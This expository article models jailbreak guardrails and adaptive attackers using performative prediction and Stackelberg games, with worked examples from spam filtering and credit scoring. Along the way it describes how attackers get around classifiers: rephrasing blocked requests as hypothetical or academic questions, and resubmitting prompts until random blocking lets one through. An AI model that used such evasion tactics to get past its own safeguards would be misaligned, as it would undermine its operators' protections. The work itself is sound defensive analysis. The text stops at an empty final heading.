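# Performative stability and Stackelberg games as models of jailbreak guardrails and the attackers who adapt to them

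## Guardrails, adaptive attackers and two kinds of equilibrium

A guardrail is a classifier that screens a language model's prompts or replies and blocks those it classifies as harmful. A jailbreak is a prompt written to get an answer that the model or its guardrail should refuse. Once an operator deploys a guardrail, people whose prompts are blocked write different ones, so the choice of classifier affects the prompts it later receives. Two theories describe this loop. Adversarial classification treats it as a Stackelberg game, in which one player commits to a move and the other responds. Performative prediction, a branch of machine-learning theory that dates from 2020, studies predictive models that change the data they operate on, particularly those that remain the best fit to the data they cause. Both theories can often use the same equations, but they can lead to different guardrails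 for the same attackers.

### Two errors and a moving target

*Yesterday's Shield, Today's Spear* (Ming, Chen and colleagues, 2026) describes a guardrail as a separate model that checks both what users send to the main model and what the main model answers. Guardrails are usually small. The paper's guardrail, which the security company Sangfor runs in production, has 1.7 billion parameters. Because a small guardrail is separate from the main model, an operator can retrain it within a day and avoid the expense of retraining the main model.

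Such a classifier can err by blocking a benign request (a false positive) or by passing a harmful one (a false negative), and an operator can usually reduce one kind of error by accepting more of the other. Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) gives an example from a commercial model, Claude Fable 5. The company deliberately sets its cybersecurity classifiers to flag some requests that are probably harmless, which it calls a "safety margin". After researchers at Amazon reported a way to bypass the classifiers in June 2026, Anthropic trained a new one that blocks the reported technique in over 99% of cases but also flags more benign requests during routine coding and debugging.

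The trade-off between the errors isn't fixed, however. At launch, Fable 5's safeguards blocked almost all biology queries. Anthropic then rewrote the rules for what the biology classifier should catch and retrained it. *Improving Fable 5's biology safeguards* (Anthropic, 2026) reports that the new version produced about 85% fewer biology-related blocks in the company's tests and that it still generally flags harmful material.

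Because of the trade-off, evaluators often fix one error rate and measure the other. *Beyond AUROC* (2026), an evaluation of detectors that read a model's internal states, lets each detector block 5% of benign requests, or 1% in a stricter setting, and compares how well they detect known families of jailbreaks. The attackers in this test submit published jailbreaks and have no access to the detector, so the results describe its performance at release. That performance could be quite different after attackers have had a month to adapt.

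In *Performative Scenario Optimization*, Zhu and Han (2026) give a simple account of why attackers change their prompts. When a guardrail blocks an openly malicious request, the attacker has a language model rewrite it, for instance as a hypothetical or academic question, and sends it again with the same intent. Zhu and Han argue this from incentives and do not measure it. Ming and colleagues do document change in the field. Updating Sangfor's guardrail by hand took from a few days to a couple of weeks per threat, and the team could handle three or four new kinds of threat a month while new variants appeared daily. But Sangfor's staff also collect new techniques from preprints and security forums, and they found some gaps because a customer's traffic contained a kind of harm, such as help with gambling, on which nobody had trained the guardrail. Much of this would have turned up whichever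 classifier the company had been running, and both theories cover only the changes in traffic that the guardrail causes.

### Traffic as a function of the classifier

The basic definitions of performative prediction come from Perdomo, Zrnic and colleagues (2020), in *Performative Prediction*. Write θ for the parameters of a classifier, that is, its weights and thresholds. The distribution map D(θ) is the distribution of traffic that results from deploying the classifier with parameters θ. Let x be a request together with its true label, harmful or benign, and let ℓ(x; θ) be the loss that the classifier incurs on it. For a guardrail the loss would put a price on each of the two errors. The performative risk is the expected loss of a classifier on the traffic that its own deployment causes:

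PR(θ) = E[ℓ(x; θ)], with x drawn from D(θ).

In ordinary machine learning the distribution is given and only the loss depends on θ. Here θ appears twice, and there are two sensible ways to look for a good value. The performative optimum θ_PO is the classifier with the lowest performative risk:

θ_PO minimizes E[ℓ(x; θ)] over θ, with x drawn from D(θ).

To find it, the operator has to anticipate how traffic would respond to every classifier under consideration. A performatively stable point θ_PS is a classifier that is optimal on the traffic it causes:

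θ_PS minimizes E[ℓ(x; θ)] over θ, with x drawn from D(θ_PS).

In this formula the traffic stays put while θ varies. An operator who has deployed θ_PS, collects fresh traffic and refits the classifier gets θ_PS back. Stable points are thus the resting places of repeated retraining, the procedure in which the operator refits the classifier to the traffic caused by the last version, deploys the result, and does the same again. (The papers call it repeated risk minimization.)

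By definition, the performative risk of the optimum is never higher than that of a stable point. Stability has the advantage that an operator can check it. In the test described in *Performative Prediction* (Hardt and Mendler-Dünner, 2023), the operator collects data under current conditions, fits the best model to them, and sees whether it beats the deployed one. The paper compares stable points to echo chambers, since the data at such a point give the operator no reason to doubt the model even if a much better one exists. An operator can't test for the optimum in a comparable way using current data alone, because those data don't show what traffic another classifier would have caused. According to *Dissecting Performative Prediction* (Kehrenberg, Sanguino Bautiste and colleagues, 2026), finding the optimum generally requires exploring the whole distribution map, while retraining samples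 it only at the classifiers actually deployed.

The sensitivity ε is the most that the traffic distribution can move per unit of change in the classifier's parameters. Perdomo and colleagues measure this movement in earth mover's distance, the smallest average distance that probability must be moved to turn one distribution into the other. The feedback ratio is ρ = εβ/γ, where β is the smoothness of the loss (a cap on how fast its slope changes) and γ is its strong convexity (its minimum curvature). The ratio is low when traffic moves little in response to changes in the classifier and the loss rises steeply as the parameters move away from their best values.

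The basic formalism also assumes that deploying the same classifier again produces the same traffic, whatever the operator ran in between. This simplification matters for jailbreaks because an attacker who has learned to write around last month's filter presumably still knows how to do so when the operator brings back an older one.

### Leaders, followers and the link between the theories

Game theory describes the same situation with two decision-makers. A player's best response is the action that maximizes their payoff given what the other player does. *Convergence of Learning Dynamics in Stackelberg Games* (Fiez, Chasnov and Ratliff, 2019) compares two kinds of equilibrium. In a Nash equilibrium, both players act at once and each action is a best response to the other, so neither player can gain by changing only their own action. In a Stackelberg game, the leader moves first, and the follower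 sees that move and plays a best response. The Stackelberg equilibrium is the outcome when the leader anticipates this response and chooses the move that maximizes their own payoff.

Let L(θ, a) be the guardrail operator's loss when the classifier is θ and the attackers do a. At a Nash equilibrium, θ minimizes L(θ, a) with a held fixed, and a is the attackers' best response to θ. At the Stackelberg equilibrium with the operator leading, θ minimizes L(θ, a(θ)), where a(θ) is the attackers' best response to θ. In *Who Leads and Who Follows in Strategic Classification?*, Zrnic, Mazumdar and colleagues (2021) illustrate the operator's lead with a spam filter that stays in place for many months, which gives spammers a strong incentive to write the emails most likely to pass it. If the operator updates much faster than the spammers do, the spammers can become the leaders instead.

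The defender, as leader, can choose more than a classifier. Anthropic states on its support pages that it bills users for some requests that its classifiers block before any output, "to disrupt coordinated attacks on our safeguards". It does so in the three categories where its false-positive rates are lowest, one of which is biology. Charging for each blocked attempt raises attackers' costs before they choose a method, and a low false-positive rate means that most benign users don't pay the charge.

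The two pairs of definitions are connected when traffic changes only through best responses. In that case, D(θ) is the distribution produced by drawing a request from the traffic that existed before any classifier and letting its sender change it in whatever way brings the greatest benefit, net of the cost of the change. The leader's loss L(θ, a(θ)) is then the performative risk, and Perdomo and colleagues conclude that the Stackelberg equilibrium with the classifier leading is the same as the performative optimum.

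A stable point corresponds to a Nash equilibrium, since in both the operator optimizes against behaviour that it takes as given. Anagnostides, Chauhan and colleagues (2026) state this correspondence without qualification in *On the Computational Complexity of Performative Prediction*. Jagadeesan, Mendler-Dünner and Hardt (2021), in *Alternative Microfoundations for Strategic Classification*, say only that the concepts "closely relate", and add in a footnote that for fully informed, payoff-maximizing agents, every local Nash equilibrium in pure strategies (without randomizing) is a locally stable point. Zhu and Han prove both directions of the correspondence for their own model, which has a homogeneous population of attackers. The correspondence is safe enough for comparing guardrail models, provided that attackers give best responses.

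Mathematically, adversarial classification in its Stackelberg form and performative prediction describe the same loop but tend to select different points in it. To build a Stackelberg model, the defender must specify what attackers want and how much effort it takes them to change a prompt. Zhu and Han object that real attackers are too varied and inventive for anyone to specify this reliably, and that a defender who gets it wrong will optimize against the wrong opponent. They propose treating the attackers as a black box and sampling the traffic that results from deploying each classifier. These samples are enough for retraining, but they lead, at best, to a stable point. The Stackelberg equilibrium is also the solution of a single round of commitment and reply, whereas repeated retraining produces a sequence of versions that one could compare with an operator's release history.

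### One marker, two weights

A small example shows how far apart the two answers can be. Suppose a filter relies on one textual marker, say a habit of formatting that is common in jailbreaks. Let the marker count as +1 when a request has it and −1 when it doesn't, and let the true label be +1 for harmful and −1 for benign. The filter's score is the marker value times a weight θ. If z is the average product of marker and label, half the squared error of the score comes to 1/2 + θ²/2 − θz. Dropping the constant leaves the loss

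θ²/2 − θz.

A filter that ignores the marker has θ = 0 and a loss of zero, so a negative loss is better than ignoring it. The number z measures how useful the marker currently is. If half the traffic is harmful and benign requests never carry the marker, z is the share of harmful requests that still carry it.

Attackers differ in how much trouble it is for them to drop the habit. Let their costs lie evenly between 0 and 1/k, and let each attacker drop the marker as soon as the weight on it exceeds the cost. A weight of θ then drives off a share kθ of them, and

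z = 1 − kθ

for as long as anyone still uses the marker. The number k expresses how easily attackers adapt. Take k = 0.5.

Before there is any filter, every jailbreak carries the marker and z = 1. For a given z the loss is lowest at θ = z, so an operator who trains on this early traffic chooses a weight of 1. Deployment then drives half the attackers off the marker, and the filter's loss on the traffic it actually meets is zero, no better than having ignored the marker altogether. Retraining on the new traffic gives 0.5, the next round 0.75, then 0.625 and 0.6875. The weights close in on the value that reproduces itself, θ = 1 − kθ, which is

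θ_PS = 1/(1 + k) = 0.667, with a loss of −0.222.

The leader puts the attackers' reply into the loss before minimizing it. The loss becomes θ²/2 − θ(1 − kθ), and its lowest point is

θ_PO = 1/(1 + 2k) = 0.5, with a loss of −0.25.

Extra weight on the marker makes the filter respond more strongly to jailbreaks that carry it, but also leads a few more attackers to drop the marker, which makes all the existing weight less useful. The retraining operator ignores this second effect, but the leader accounts for it and so uses the marker less. Hardt and Mendler-Dünner call the first effect "learning", which is fitting current data well, and the second "steering", which is moving the data to where a good fit is possible. Lowering the weight from the stable 0.667 to 0.5 worsens the loss on the old traffic from −0.222 to −0.208. Some attackers then find the marker safe enough to keep, so its share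 among jailbreaks recovers from 67% to 75% and the loss falls to −0.25.

A routine update would replace the better filter. With 75% of jailbreaks carrying the marker, retraining would set the weight to 0.75, for a predicted loss of −0.281. Once that weight is live, the share drops to 62.5% and the actual loss is −0.188. In the sequence above, retraining reaches the leader's weight in its second round, but only because k happens to be 0.5, and it moves away in the next round. To stay at the leader's weight, the operator has to commit to a filter that looks underfitted on its own logs.

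In an appendix, Kehrenberg and colleagues call the outcome of a Stackelberg game "the Nash equilibrium" and equate it with performative optimality. The marker example contradicts this in the simultaneous game, because at θ = 0.5 the operator would gain by moving to 0.75 if the attackers' behaviour stayed fixed. Their statement holds if the follower's strategy is a rule that specifies a reply to every θ, since a leader who deviates then meets a different reply. Most of the literature avoids the confusion by associating Nash with stability and Stackelberg with optimality.

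When the reaction undermines the prediction, as attackers' reactions can be expected to, the leader does better by giving the feature less weight than it has at the stable point. The opposite holds in an example from Perdomo and colleagues, where the task is to predict a biased coin whose bias shifts towards the prediction. Up to constants, the loss is the same as the marker filter's with the sign of the feedback reversed, and the performative optimum gives the feature more weight than the stable point does.

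### Three meanings of convergence

The claim that a guardrail and its attackers "converge" may mean that an equilibrium exists, that retraining reaches it, or that the defender does well at it. An equilibrium can exist without retraining ever reaching it, and retraining can reach one where the defender does badly.

A stable point may not exist when traffic reacts abruptly. Perdomo and colleagues describe a case with a single prediction θ between 0 and 1, where the outcome is 0 if θ is at least one half and 1 if it is less. Whatever the operator predicts is wrong, and retraining alternates between 1 and 0 forever. A performative optimum still exists, at one half. At least one stable point exists if traffic reacts continuously, with finite sensitivity, and the loss is convex and continuous over a bounded set of classifiers.

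Repeated retraining may not reach a stable point even when one exists. Suppose attackers in the marker example adapt four times as easily, so that k = 2 and the stable weight is 1/3. An operator who starts from a weight of 1 drives every attacker off the marker, finds it useless, sets the weight to 0, sees the marker return in every jailbreak, and goes back to 1. The average loss over this cycle is +0.25, so the filter does worse than one that ignores the marker. Perdomo and colleagues prove that retraining reaches a unique stable point whenever ρ is below 1, but in this example ρ equals k, so their guarantee doesn't apply. Anagnostides and colleagues study the same quadratic loss with many parameters. They show that once ρ is even slightly above 1, finding an approximately stable point by any method can be as hard as computing Nash equilibria in general games, which has no known efficient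 method.

How well the equilibrium serves the defender again depends on how strongly attackers react. Perdomo and colleagues show that any stable point lies within 2Lε/γ of any optimum, where L is the steepest rate at which the loss changes with the data. This bound is small when traffic is insensitive to the filter but can be loose otherwise. For the marker filter with k = 0.5 and weights between 0 and 1, it allows a distance of 1, while the true distance is 0.167. The stable weight achieves 89% of the leader's reduction in loss at k = 0.5 and 56% at k = 2. At k = 10, even the leader reduces the loss only from 0 to −0.024, because attackers abandon the marker almost as soon as the filter gives it any weight. An operator whose successive versions hardly differ any more may have reached a stable point of this kind, where the filter is the best one for the traffic it produces but stops very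 little.

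## Spam filters: the classifier that commits first

The game model of adversarial classification comes from work on email spam. Early spam filters scored messages by their words, and spammers soon learned to add innocent words and to break up suspicious ones with punctuation. When people updated the filters to catch these tricks, spammers found others. In *Adversarial Classification*, Dalvi, Domingos and colleagues (2004) wanted to replace some of these manual repairs with a filter that predicts what the spammer will do. They noted that existing methods for data that drift over time didn't help, because they don't let the drift depend on the classifier.

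### The price of a word

The starting point is naive Bayes, the standard spam filter of the time. For each word in a message, it takes the logarithm of the ratio of the word's frequency in spam to its frequency in legitimate mail. It adds up these values as if the words were independent, and blocks the message if the total exceeds a threshold. The threshold depends on how much worse it is to lose a legitimate message than to deliver spam.

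The spammer knows all this, and every change to a message has a cost. Suppose a message is 5 points over the threshold and some innocent words take off 2 points each. Adding three of them gets the message through. In general, words differ in both cost and effect, and finding the lowest-cost set of changes that gets a message through is a version of the knapsack problem. That problem is hard in the worst case, but Dalvi and colleagues solve it approximately, to any desired precision, by rounding the scores. If even the lowest-cost set of changes costs more than a delivered message is worth, the spammer sends the original.

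To counter this spammer, the filter takes each innocent-looking message and estimates the total probability of all the spam that the spammer would have turned into exactly that message. It then compares this with the probability that the message is legitimate. There are far too many possible originals to check one by one, but the spammer makes only necessary changes, so undoing any one of them must push the score back over the threshold. The filter can ignore every change that fails this test, which narrows the search.

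One of the two test collections, Ling-Spam, came from a linguistics mailing list and held 2,412 legitimate and 481 spam messages. A delivered spam message was worth 20 units to the spammer, who could add words at 1 unit per word or 0.1 units per character, or replace words with synonyms at 1 unit each. The table shows how many spam messages each filter missed when blocking a legitimate message counted as ten times worse than missing spam.

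| Spammer's method | Plain filter | Filter that anticipates the spammer |
|---|---|---|
| No changes | 94 | not reported |
| Adding words | 481 | 93 |
| Adding words, priced by length | 477 | 94 |
| Using synonyms | 408 | 164 |

By adding at most 20 words per message, the spammer gets all 481 spam messages past the plain filter. The filter's reply undoes nearly all of the damage when the spammer adds words and most of it when the spammer uses synonyms. It also reduces false positives, from two to none in both word-adding scenarios. Because the spammer disguises almost all spam, a message that resembles undisguised spam is more likely to be legitimate, and the filter can let it through.

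These numbers measure how much a filter gains by predicting the attacker correctly. The spammer in the experiment was an algorithm, and the filter had its exact specification, including the penalties for changing a message. A real spammer who added a few more words than necessary would no longer fit the pattern the filter looks for.

Dalvi and colleagues also did not solve for an equilibrium. They computed the spammer's best response to the plain filter and the filter's best response to that spammer, but not the spammer's best response to the improved filter. Their filter is not a Stackelberg leader either, because it adapts to a spammer who is still attacking the plain filter. They stated that a Nash equilibrium exists in a special case, where each alteration either costs one unit or is impossible, but finding it requires the exact probability of every possible message, which neither side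 has. They left the general case open.

### Committing to a filter that the spammer can see

The operator properly moves first in the model of Brückner and Scheffer (2011), in *Stackelberg Games for Adversarial Prediction Problems*. The operator commits to the weights θ of a filter, the senders see them, and the senders then change their mail. To choose well, the operator has to solve a bilevel program, an optimization problem that contains another one. Let xᵢ be the word features of the i-th email in the training data, θ·xᵢ its spam score, and x̃ᵢ the version that its sender would write in response to the filter. With all emails weighted equally, the operator

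minimizes over θ: the average of ℓ(x̃ᵢ; θ), plus a penalty on large weights,

where each x̃ᵢ minimizes a(θ·x̃ᵢ) + (c/2)‖x̃ᵢ − xᵢ‖².

The function ℓ is again the filter's loss, given the email's true label. The function a is the sender's loss, which rises with the spam score. The last term is the sender's penalty for changing the email, which grows with the square of the distance between the old and new versions, and c sets the penalty's weight.

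Without the cost term, senders could lower their scores without limit. In the simplest case, the sender's loss is the score itself, and the best reply is x̃ᵢ = xᵢ − θ/c, which lowers the score by ‖θ‖²/c. Doubling all the weights would quadruple this reduction. As in the marker example, senders respond to weight on a feature by changing that feature, which makes the weight less effective, and a leader takes this into account. When c is very large, senders change almost nothing and the program effectively reduces to ordinary training.

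A more realistic version uses a logistic loss for the sender, which flattens once the score is low, so senders of legitimate mail have little reason to change their messages. At c = 4, the model predicts that a spammer adds about 15 words to a message and deletes about 18, while a legitimate sender adds and deletes fewer than two. At c = 1,024, even the spammer makes fewer than two changes on average.

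Bilevel programs are hard to solve in general. Brückner and Scheffer simplify the problem by assuming that senders can move an email to any point in the feature space, including points that correspond to no actual text. The best reply for each email then lies on a line through the original email in the direction of θ, so a single number describes it. An equation determines that number, which lets them replace the inner problem with a list of constraints that standard software can handle. The software finds a local optimum, which may not be the best solution overall.

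They trained each filter on 200 spam and 200 legitimate emails drawn from the oldest 4,000 in a collection, then tested it on the later emails in chronological order. The largest of the four collections held about 170,000 emails that an email provider had gathered between 2007 and 2010. They divided the later emails in each collection into 20 periods, which gives 80 comparisons for each pair of methods. The score was the F-measure, which combines the share of blocked messages that are spam with the share of spam that the filter blocks. The Stackelberg filter with logistic loss did significantly better than ordinary logistic regression in 57 comparisons and significantly worse in 5. The count was 48 to 9 against a filter that assumes the sender wants to do as much damage as possible, but only 16 to 14 against an earlier filter based on the Nash equilibrium.

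The game-based filters' advantage over ordinary filters was largest with small training sets and shrank as these grew. It almost disappeared in a collection that covered only about three months, presumably because the mail had hardly changed. This suggests that the game-based filters cope better with change, but the test can't show that committing first helps. The emails were already archived and the spammers had never seen the filters, so they weren't reacting to θ.

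### When neither side sees the other's move

A year later, Brückner and Scheffer, now with Christian Kanzow, argued for the simultaneous game in *Static Prediction Games for Adversarial Learning Problems* (2012). They considered the Stackelberg model usually "a pessimistic approximation of reality" because it gives the attacker full information about the filter. Email providers and credit card companies don't publish complete descriptions of their defences. A filter built to withstand an attacker who has read its weights may give up accuracy for protection it doesn't need.

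The 2011 paper had argued the opposite. A spammer who can probe the filter learns something about it before writing the next campaign, so the Nash solution loses its guarantee. The near-tie of 16 to 14 doesn't settle the question. In the 2011 test, the Nash filter had the more consistent record against plain logistic regression, with 72 wins and no losses.

Preparing a filter for an attacker makes it perform worse when there is no attack, even in the simultaneous game. In one experiment, Brückner and colleagues ran ordinary and Nash versions of logistic regression on an email provider's data, with and without simulated changes by the senders. Without changes, the ordinary filter had an F-measure of 0.957 and the Nash filter 0.924. When the senders played their equilibrium reply, the ordinary filter fell to 0.912 while the Nash filter stayed at 0.925. The Nash filter therefore scored 0.033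 lower without the changes and 0.013 higher with them. The trade-off was better on a collection of mailing-list emails, where the Nash filter scored 0.003 lower without the changes and 0.018 higher with them.

A Nash strategy also makes sense only if both sides expect the same equilibrium. If there are several and each side plays its part in a different one, both can do arbitrarily badly. At least one equilibrium exists if both sides' losses are smooth and convex, their penalties are strongly convex, and their choices lie in bounded, convex sets. To guarantee that there is only one, Brückner and colleagues mainly add two conditions. The two losses must have the same curvature at every score, as they do, for instance, when both sides use logistic losses that pull in opposite directions. The operator's penalty coefficient on large weights, multiplied by the sender's penalty coefficient c for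 changing emails, must also be large enough. With equally weighted emails, an operator coefficient of at least 1/c is sufficient, so the operator must penalize large weights more heavily to meet this bound when emails are easier to change.

This second condition resembles the requirement that the feedback ratio stay below 1, since both compare how far the data move with how strongly curvature holds the classifier in place. The condition isn't a sharp boundary. When the authors violated it by a factor of up to four, their algorithms still found the same equilibrium from every starting point. At factors of eight and sixteen, some runs failed to converge or moved toward different equilibria.

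Modern guardrails are neural networks, whose loss is not convex in their weights, so the uniqueness result doesn't cover them. Gao, Liu and Yu (2022) prove in *Achieve Optimal Adversarial Accuracy for Adversarial Deep Learning using Stackelberg Game* that a Stackelberg equilibrium exists when the leader chooses among neural networks of a fixed structure. They note that a Nash equilibrium for such networks generally requires the players to randomize. But their attacker can change an input only within a small fixed radius, which fits barely visible changes to an image much better than a rewritten prompt.

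### A threshold drawn at random

Randomizing can be necessary even with very simple classifiers. *A Game-Theoretic Analysis of Adversarial Classification* (Dritsoula, Loiseau and Musacchio, 2016) studies a defender who can't tell whether a user is an attacker. The attacker chooses how aggressively to act, gains more by being more aggressive, and incurs a fixed penalty if the defender detects it. Ordinary users behave according to a known distribution, and flagging one of them counts against the defender as a false alarm.

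In their numerical example, a user can access a valuable server up to 100 times. An attacker gains 1 from each access and loses 120 if detected, while the defender loses 140 for each false alarm. One user in five is an attacker, and ordinary users access the server 20 times on average. If the defender flags everyone with at least 60 accesses, attackers stop at 59, the defender lowers the threshold to 59, and both numbers keep falling. Once attackers are at 23, a threshold low enough to catch them would flag so many ordinary users that the defender does better to flag nobody. Attackers then go up to 100 and the cycle repeats, so no fixed threshold is an equilibrium.

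Solving for these numbers gives an equilibrium in which the defender chooses at random, using each threshold from 24 to 100 with probability 1/120 and flagging nobody in the remaining 36% of cases. One more access then raises the attacker's chance of detection by 1/120, for an expected loss of 1, which exactly cancels the value of the access. Attackers therefore gain 23 on average at any level from 23 to 100. They spread themselves over these levels roughly in proportion to the number of ordinary users at each, which keeps the defender indifferent between the thresholds. Dritsoula and colleagues prove that, in their model generally, the defender needs only thresholds on the attacker's reward, and the probability of each is mostly proportional to the extra reward at that point.

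The defender could even publish the probabilities. False alarms don't depend on what the attacker does, so the attacker's best reply to any lottery is also the worst one for the defender. The equilibrium lottery is therefore also the best one to commit to, as long as attackers can't see which threshold is drawn. Once the defender randomizes, it makes no difference in this game whether the defender moves first or both sides move simultaneously.

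The model doesn't extend directly to filters that block. It assumes that attackers keep their reward even after detection, and Dritsoula and colleagues exclude spam filtering for this reason, since a spammer gains nothing from a message that nobody sees. An attacker likewise gains nothing from a harmful answer that a guardrail stops. The model would better describe an operator who reviews conversations afterwards and closes accounts. Its single round also leaves out repeated attempts, which weaken random blocking. If a guardrail blocks a given prompt 64% of the time, independently on each attempt, an attacker who sends it five times has an 89% chance of getting it through at least once. Charging for blocked requests, as Anthropic does, makes such repetition more expensive.

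### From spammers to jailbreakers

All these models make strong assumptions about what the attacker knows. Dalvi and colleagues assume the spammer knows the filter's parameters and even its training results, an assumption Lowd and Meek called "unrealistic" in *Adversarial Learning*. *Adversarial Classification on Social Networks* (Yu, Vorobeychik and Alfeld, 2018) still gives the attacker the parameters of every detector in the network. A person trying to jailbreak a commercial model usually can't see the guardrail's weights but can see whether a request goes through. This attacker knows more than the one in the simultaneous game but less than the one in the Stackelberg game, and learns more with every attempt.

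Secrecy can help the defender a good deal until attackers adapt. In another example, Dritsoula and colleagues give the defender a second feature to classify by. The defender gains from it while attackers are unaware of it, but loses most of that gain when they find out and adjust. An operator who computes the leader's solution from the start gives up the temporary gain for a filter that remains effective after attackers discover how it works.

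The cost of changing a message is harder still to estimate. The 2004 experiments simply assumed one unit per word. Brückner and colleagues tried to estimate their cost parameter from more recent emails held back from training, but it had almost no effect on performance there, although it clearly mattered on later mail. They ended up using one value for all four collections. For jailbreaks, the form of the cost is uncertain as well as its size. Zhu and Han's attacker has a language model rewrite the whole prompt, which changes many word features with very little effort. Counting changed words doesn't measure what is probably the real constraint, that the new prompt must still get a useful answer, much as a disguised advertisement must still sell the product.

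Moving first is an advantage only for an operator who can predict fairly well how attackers will adapt, as the marker example shows. Suppose attackers adapt with k = 0.5 but the operator prepares for k = 2. The operator commits to a weight of 0.2 and gets a loss of −0.16, when simple retraining would have reached −0.222. If the operator instead prepares for k = 0.5 and attackers adapt with k = 2, the operator commits to a weight of 0.5. All the attackers then abandon the marker, and the loss is +0.125, which is worse than ignoring the marker altogether.

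The number of attackers matters too. Brückner and Scheffer merge all senders, honest and abusive, into a single player. Dritsoula and colleagues have one type of attacker and say that the game would be significantly different with two. The marker example allows attackers with different costs, but one response curve can describe them all because they can only drop the marker. People who write jailbreaks want different things and use different methods. Someone after gambling advice may give up when a prompt fails, while someone after help with a weapon may keep trying for weeks, so one average cost would describe neither of them.

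### One commitment, no timetable

Even with the right assumptions, a Stackelberg solution shows the operator what to deploy only if the filter will stay in place and attackers will respond as modeled. The bilevel program has no variable for time, so it can't be used to predict how long attackers will take to find their best reply, the error rate while they look for it, or the result of retraining on the altered traffic. Observing whether successive guardrail versions settle down or keep changing would therefore neither confirm nor refute the Stackelberg model.

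Brückner and colleagues recognize this limit in their own setting. They write that repeated rounds of a simultaneous game are a better model if an operator can add each attack to the training data and update the filter, but they analyse only a single round. In their experiments, convergence means that an algorithm has computed an equilibrium from a fixed set of 400 emails, before either side has made a move.

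In a small experiment in the 2004 paper, Dalvi and colleagues had a filter and a spammer take turns adapting to each other on the Ling-Spam data. The spammer could only add words. In each round, it trained a naive Bayes copy of the current filter from the filter's outputs and found the smallest change that would evade the copy. The filter then adapted to that change. The filter did better than plain naive Bayes in every round, but the two sides never reached an equilibrium, and the filter's performance alternated between two values.

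The cause was the stock of innocent words. When spammers add the most innocent words to their messages, those words become common in spam, and the next filter stops treating them as innocent. Spammers then switch to other words, so the first set disappears from spam and looks innocent again, and spammers return to it a round later. The marker filter with k = 2 cycles in the same way. One of the questions Dalvi and colleagues left for future work was under what conditions repeated play converges.

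## Credit scoring: when repeated retraining settles down

Dalvi and colleagues left open the question of when a filter and its opponents stop adapting to each other. Perdomo and colleagues answered part of it by proving that retraining settles down when the feedback ratio ρ is below 1. Their worked example is a bank that predicts which loan applicants will default. Applicants want a low predicted risk, much as a spammer wants a low spam score, and they adjust their applications to how the bank scores them.

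### Applicants who respond to the score

The simulation starts from a public credit dataset with 18,357 people, 45% of whom defaulted. The bank sees ten features of each person. Applicants can change three of them: how much of their available credit they use, how many credit lines they have open and how many real-estate loans they hold. The other seven, such as age, stay fixed. Perdomo and colleagues scaled every feature so that a change of 1 is one standard deviation.

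An applicant gains from a lower score and pays for each change. If x is the original application and x′ the one that the bank receives, the applicant's payoff is

−θ·x′ − ‖x′ − x‖²/(2ε).

This is highest at x′ = x − εθ for the three changeable features. In the simplest case, Brückner and Scheffer's email senders respond the same way, with a cost parameter c = 1/ε. The value ε is also a valid sensitivity for the theorem, because changing the bank's weights by one unit moves each application by at most ε.

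In each round, the bank fits a logistic regression to the current applications and deploys it, and the applicants respond. Perdomo and colleagues tried sensitivities (ε) of 0.01, 1, 100 and 1,000. Retraining converged within a few rounds when ε was small and diverged when it was too large. A reduced version with only two features, both of which applicants could change, gives a better idea of where retraining stops converging. The weights converged to a point close to the performative optimum at ε = 25 and oscillated at ε = 100.

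The dataset describes real people, but their reactions are simulated. Every applicant follows the formula exactly and starts from the original application in each round. Changing the application has no effect on whether the person defaults. The simulation also leaves out an effect of actual lending, where a high predicted risk can lead to a higher interest rate, which makes default more likely. It can therefore show how retraining behaves if people respond this way, but it provides no evidence that they do.

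### Why the steps shrink

The theorem behind the simulation assumes strong convexity, bounded sensitivity and joint smoothness. Joint smoothness means that the gradient of the loss with respect to θ changes by at most β per unit of change in either θ or the data.

Write G(θ) for the classifier that the operator gets by refitting to the traffic that θ causes. Under these assumptions, for any two classifiers θ and θ′,

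‖G(θ) − G(θ′)‖ ≤ ρ‖θ − θ′‖, where ρ = εβ/γ.

To see why, imagine two operators who deploy θ and θ′ and each refit once. Their traffic differs by at most ε‖θ − θ′‖. Now evaluate the second operator's new classifier, G(θ′), on the first operator's traffic. On the traffic that produced it, the gradient of its expected loss is zero, because it is the minimum there. Smoothness means that switching to the other traffic can raise the gradient to at most βε‖θ − θ′‖. But strong convexity makes the gradient grow by at least γ per unit of distance from a minimum. A point with such a small gradient must therefore lie within βε‖θ − θ′‖/γ of the first operator's minimum, which is G(θ). (If a minimum lies at a limit of the allowed weights, an inequality replaces the zero gradient and the result is the same.)

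When ρ is below 1, refitting always brings two classifiers closer together. By a standard result, the Banach fixed-point theorem, exactly one classifier then stays where it is, and this is the stable point. Taking θ′ to be that point gives the rate of convergence:

‖θₜ − θ_PS‖ ≤ ρᵗ‖θ₀ − θ_PS‖.

How useful this is depends heavily on ρ. To be sure of reducing the initial distance by a factor of a thousand, an operator needs 10 rounds at ρ = 0.5, 66 at ρ = 0.9 and 688 at ρ = 0.99. With monthly retraining, that is ten months, five and a half years or 57 years. *Tight Lower Bounds and Improved Convergence in Performative Prediction* (Khorsandi, Gupta and colleagues, 2024) proves that nobody can improve this rate without further assumptions, because retraining is this slow on some problems.

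The theorem's condition is much stricter than necessary for some problems, including credit scoring. Perdomo and colleagues added a penalty on large weights to make the loss strongly convex, which gives γ = 1,000/18,357, or about 0.054. Since β is at least 2, the guarantee covers sensitivities no higher than about 0.027. Only one of the four sensitivities in the main simulation, 0.01, qualifies, yet the reduced version still converged at a sensitivity of 25.

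The theorem also assumes that the operator sees the whole distribution. For an operator who works from samples, Perdomo and colleagues prove only that retraining gets within a chosen distance of the stable point and stays there, provided that ρ is below one half. The number of samples the proof requires in each round grows exponentially with the number of features, which is a serious limitation for high-dimensional data such as text.

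Convergence is of little use if the stable point is a bad classifier, but the stable point lies within 2Lε/γ of the performative optimum. Let d be the distance between the two classifiers. On the stable classifier's traffic, the stable classifier has the lowest loss, so by strong convexity the optimum's loss is higher by at least γd²/2. Moving the optimum back to its own traffic can lower its loss by at most Lεd, because traffic shifts by at most εd and the loss changes by at most L per unit of shift. By definition, the optimum's loss on its own traffic is no higher than the stable classifier's loss on its own traffic. So γd²/2 is at most Lεd, and d is at most 2Lε/γ.

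Settling for the stable point also has a practical advantage. Kehrenberg and colleagues note that iterative methods are guaranteed to find the optimum only if the performative risk as a whole is convex. Perdomo and colleagues show that it can be concave even when ρ is below 1. A downhill search from a bad starting point may then end at the wrong edge of the allowed weights, while retraining on the same problem converges to the stable point from anywhere.

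### When an assumption fails

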